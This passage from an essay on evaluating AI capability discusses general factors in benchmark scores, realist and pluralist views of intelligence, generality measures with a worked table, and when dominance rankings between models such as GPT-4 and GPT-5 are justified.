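A factor this strong makes a single score useful for prediction. If the factor accounts for 75% of the variance on a benchmark where models' scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, the prediction errors have a standard deviation of 10 points. The Epoch Capabilities Index relies on the same regularity when it gives each model a single ability score.

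Other analyses find one strong factor and some structure beyond it. In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026), one factor explains almost 70% of the variance, and up to two more exceed what random data would produce. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) supports a single general factor, but finds that tests with similar content, such as mathematics, have more in common than that factor explains. An earlier study by Burnell and colleagues (2023) found three factors, for reasoning, comprehension and basic language modelling.

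The cause of the factor is even less clear in models than in people. Developers build each model to improve on the last, train it on much the same text as their competitors use, and aim at the same benchmarks. Newer models therefore tend to score higher than older ones on all the benchmarks. Krakauer removed the part of each score that the release date predicts, and the factor's share fell from 90% to 77%. Progress over time thus explains some of the pattern but not most of it. Differences in size and computing power between models of the same age may explain more. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025), which applies the method to language models, calls the analogy with human testing mathematical rather than cognitive.

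Krakauer also argues that the factor has weakened since developers began to build models that reason at length before answering, but says the sample is too small to confirm the change. The factor explained 92% of the variance on four benchmarks for models released between March 2023 and March 2024, and only 64% for those released after September 2024. The later group has just four models, and with so few, one factor would typically explain more than half the variance by chance even if the four tests were unrelated, so we can conclude almost nothing from the 64%.

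When he subtracts the factor from the scores, most of the remaining correlations turn negative, averaging −0.24. He interprets this as specialisation hidden beneath general ability. The average isn't evidence for that, because subtracting a factor that affects five tests about equally always leaves remainders that correlate at roughly −0.25 on average. The differences between pairs are more informative. Competition mathematics and advanced science still correlate at +0.59, while school arithmetic and advanced science correlate at −0.80.

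Factor analysis can't detect an ability that every model lacks. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero for storing long-term memories. If every model did, the scores wouldn't vary and the analysis would leave this ability out, however important it was.

### One quantity or many

In *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research*, Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard (2025) trace many disagreements about AI to two views of intelligence. Realists hold that intelligence is a single capacity, comparable across all systems. Pluralists hold that there are many capacities, each tied to a kind of agent and its surroundings, with no common scale. Oldenburg and colleagues classify Legg and Hutter's formula as realist because it adds up rewards from different environments.

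The pluralists' best example is the desert ant. It finds its way home across featureless ground by keeping track of the direction and distance it has travelled. This method would work badly in a forest full of obstacles, where an animal that uses landmarks would do better. Each method is best in its own setting, so neither seems best overall.

Realists reply that both animals are solving the same problem, finding a good path with limited information. Pluralists answer that this shared problem exists only in the observer's description, since the ant has no such general task. The example refutes the idea that one strategy is best everywhere, but not the use of an average over deserts and forests, which needs only a reward in each place. It also shows that the ranking under such an average depends on how much weight each place gets.

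Realists can also appeal to physics, where universal laws produce very different phenomena, and argue that universal principles of computation could likewise produce both ants and people. Pluralists object that this assumes intelligence is built from universal components, which is the point in dispute. The correlations between benchmarks don't settle this either, since Thomson's imaginary mind would produce them without any general ability.

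Pluralism also has a difficulty. If each system can be judged only in its own setting, every species that has survived is intelligent in its setting, and the word "intelligent" no longer distinguishes anything. Oldenburg and colleagues accept this and suggest that other properties would then be more useful, such as how efficient an agent is or how dangerous it is to others. An evaluator can measure those properties, but somebody choosing one agent for several jobs still has to trade success at one job against success at another.

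That choice can justify a number without settling what intelligence is. *On the universal definition of intelligence* borrows a similar approach from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who judged definitions by whether they are exact, simple, useful to science and close enough to ordinary usage, rather than whether they are true. Carnap also found that people used "probability" for two things, the degree to which evidence supports a claim and the frequency of an event, and that no broader concept covered both. "Intelligence" may also refer to separate things that no broader concept covers. An evaluator who believes in one underlying capacity can still report separate scores, because nobody has yet found a good way to measure that capacity.

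### Measuring generality instead

In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) propose evaluating models for generality instead of intelligence. They define generality as a model's expected performance over a distribution of tasks. This definition requires neither a fixed list of tasks nor a hidden quantity behind the scores, and it concerns how well the model does users' tasks, which is what users care about.

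The definition has the same form as universal intelligence, with tasks in place of environments and the chance of meeting a task in place of the weight 2^(−K). If the four areas in the first example are equally common, profile A's generality is 0.70 and B's is 0.65. Because the weights depend on how often tasks come up, researchers can check them against evidence, but a model then has a different generality for each kind of user.

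A realist could reply that a hidden ability is useful for predicting results on untried tasks. Dhar and colleagues say that a hidden ability adds nothing to the observed pattern of success, which is true of tasks already tested. To predict results on new tasks, an evaluator has to assume something about how they relate to the old ones, such as that they share a common factor. That assumption can predict well even if the factor is not a real property of the model.

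Dhar and colleagues also want to distinguish agents with the same average, since one may fail only the hardest tasks while another fails easy ones unpredictably. Their second measure of generality is 1 divided by the spread of an agent's successes over levels of difficulty. If a test has one task at each of four levels, the spread is the square root of the summed squared distances between the levels the agent solves and the average of those levels.

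| Agent | Levels solved | Average success | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 and 2 | 50% | 1.41 |
| Y | 1 and 4 | 50% | 0.47 |
| Z | 1, 2, 3 and 4 | 100% | 0.45 |

X gets a higher value than Y, as intended, but Z gets the lowest value even though it solves everything. An agent that solved only level 4 would have a spread of 0 and so infinite generality. The second measure therefore makes sense only for comparing agents with about the same overall success, and the evaluator has to report both numbers.

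### When only a partial ranking is justified

An evaluator who can't defend any way of combining the scores can still rank one agent above another if it scores at least as high on every ability and higher on at least one. GPT-5 dominates GPT-4 in this sense, scoring higher on seven of the ten abilities and the same on the other three, so no choice of weights or mean could put GPT-4 ahead. The ranking also stays the same under any rescaling that preserves the order of the scores, while an average depends on how many points each improvement is worth.

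This rule does not rank profiles A and B. No ranking is justified when each agent leads in some area and the evaluator doesn't know how often tasks need each ability, whether they need the abilities together, or what a point in one area is worth in another. Knowing some of this can be enough to rank them. If tasks need the abilities separately and the scores are chances of success, A does better overall as long as less than about 31% of tasks need the fourth ability. An employer who needs it in about one task in ten can choose A without knowing the exact share.

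The rule can rank more pairs when the abilities correlate more strongly. If ten abilities were unrelated, one agent would lead in all ten in only about 1 in 500 randomly chosen pairs. With a strong common factor, this happens much more often. The factor is therefore most helpful for comparing models of very different ability, which almost any method would rank in the same order.

Measurement error makes the rule too strict if the evaluator applies it literally. Suppose one agent is better in ten areas, and each test independently has a 95% chance of showing this. All ten tests will favor that agent only about 60% of the time. A small deficit in one area is therefore weak evidence that the agents are incomparable, and the evaluator should repeat that test before giving up on a ranking.

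The scores also have to cover the full range of both agents' abilities. Those in *A Definition of AGI* stop at the level of a well-educated adult, who gets 100% on every ability. GPT-5 ties with the adult in mathematics and in reading and writing and is behind in the other eight areas, so the adult seems to rank higher. But Hendrycks and colleagues note that current models are far better than people at some specific tasks. Without the limit, the adult would still lead at storing memories, but GPT-5 might lead in breadth of knowledge. In that case, we couldn't rank one above the other without first saying what the agent was for.
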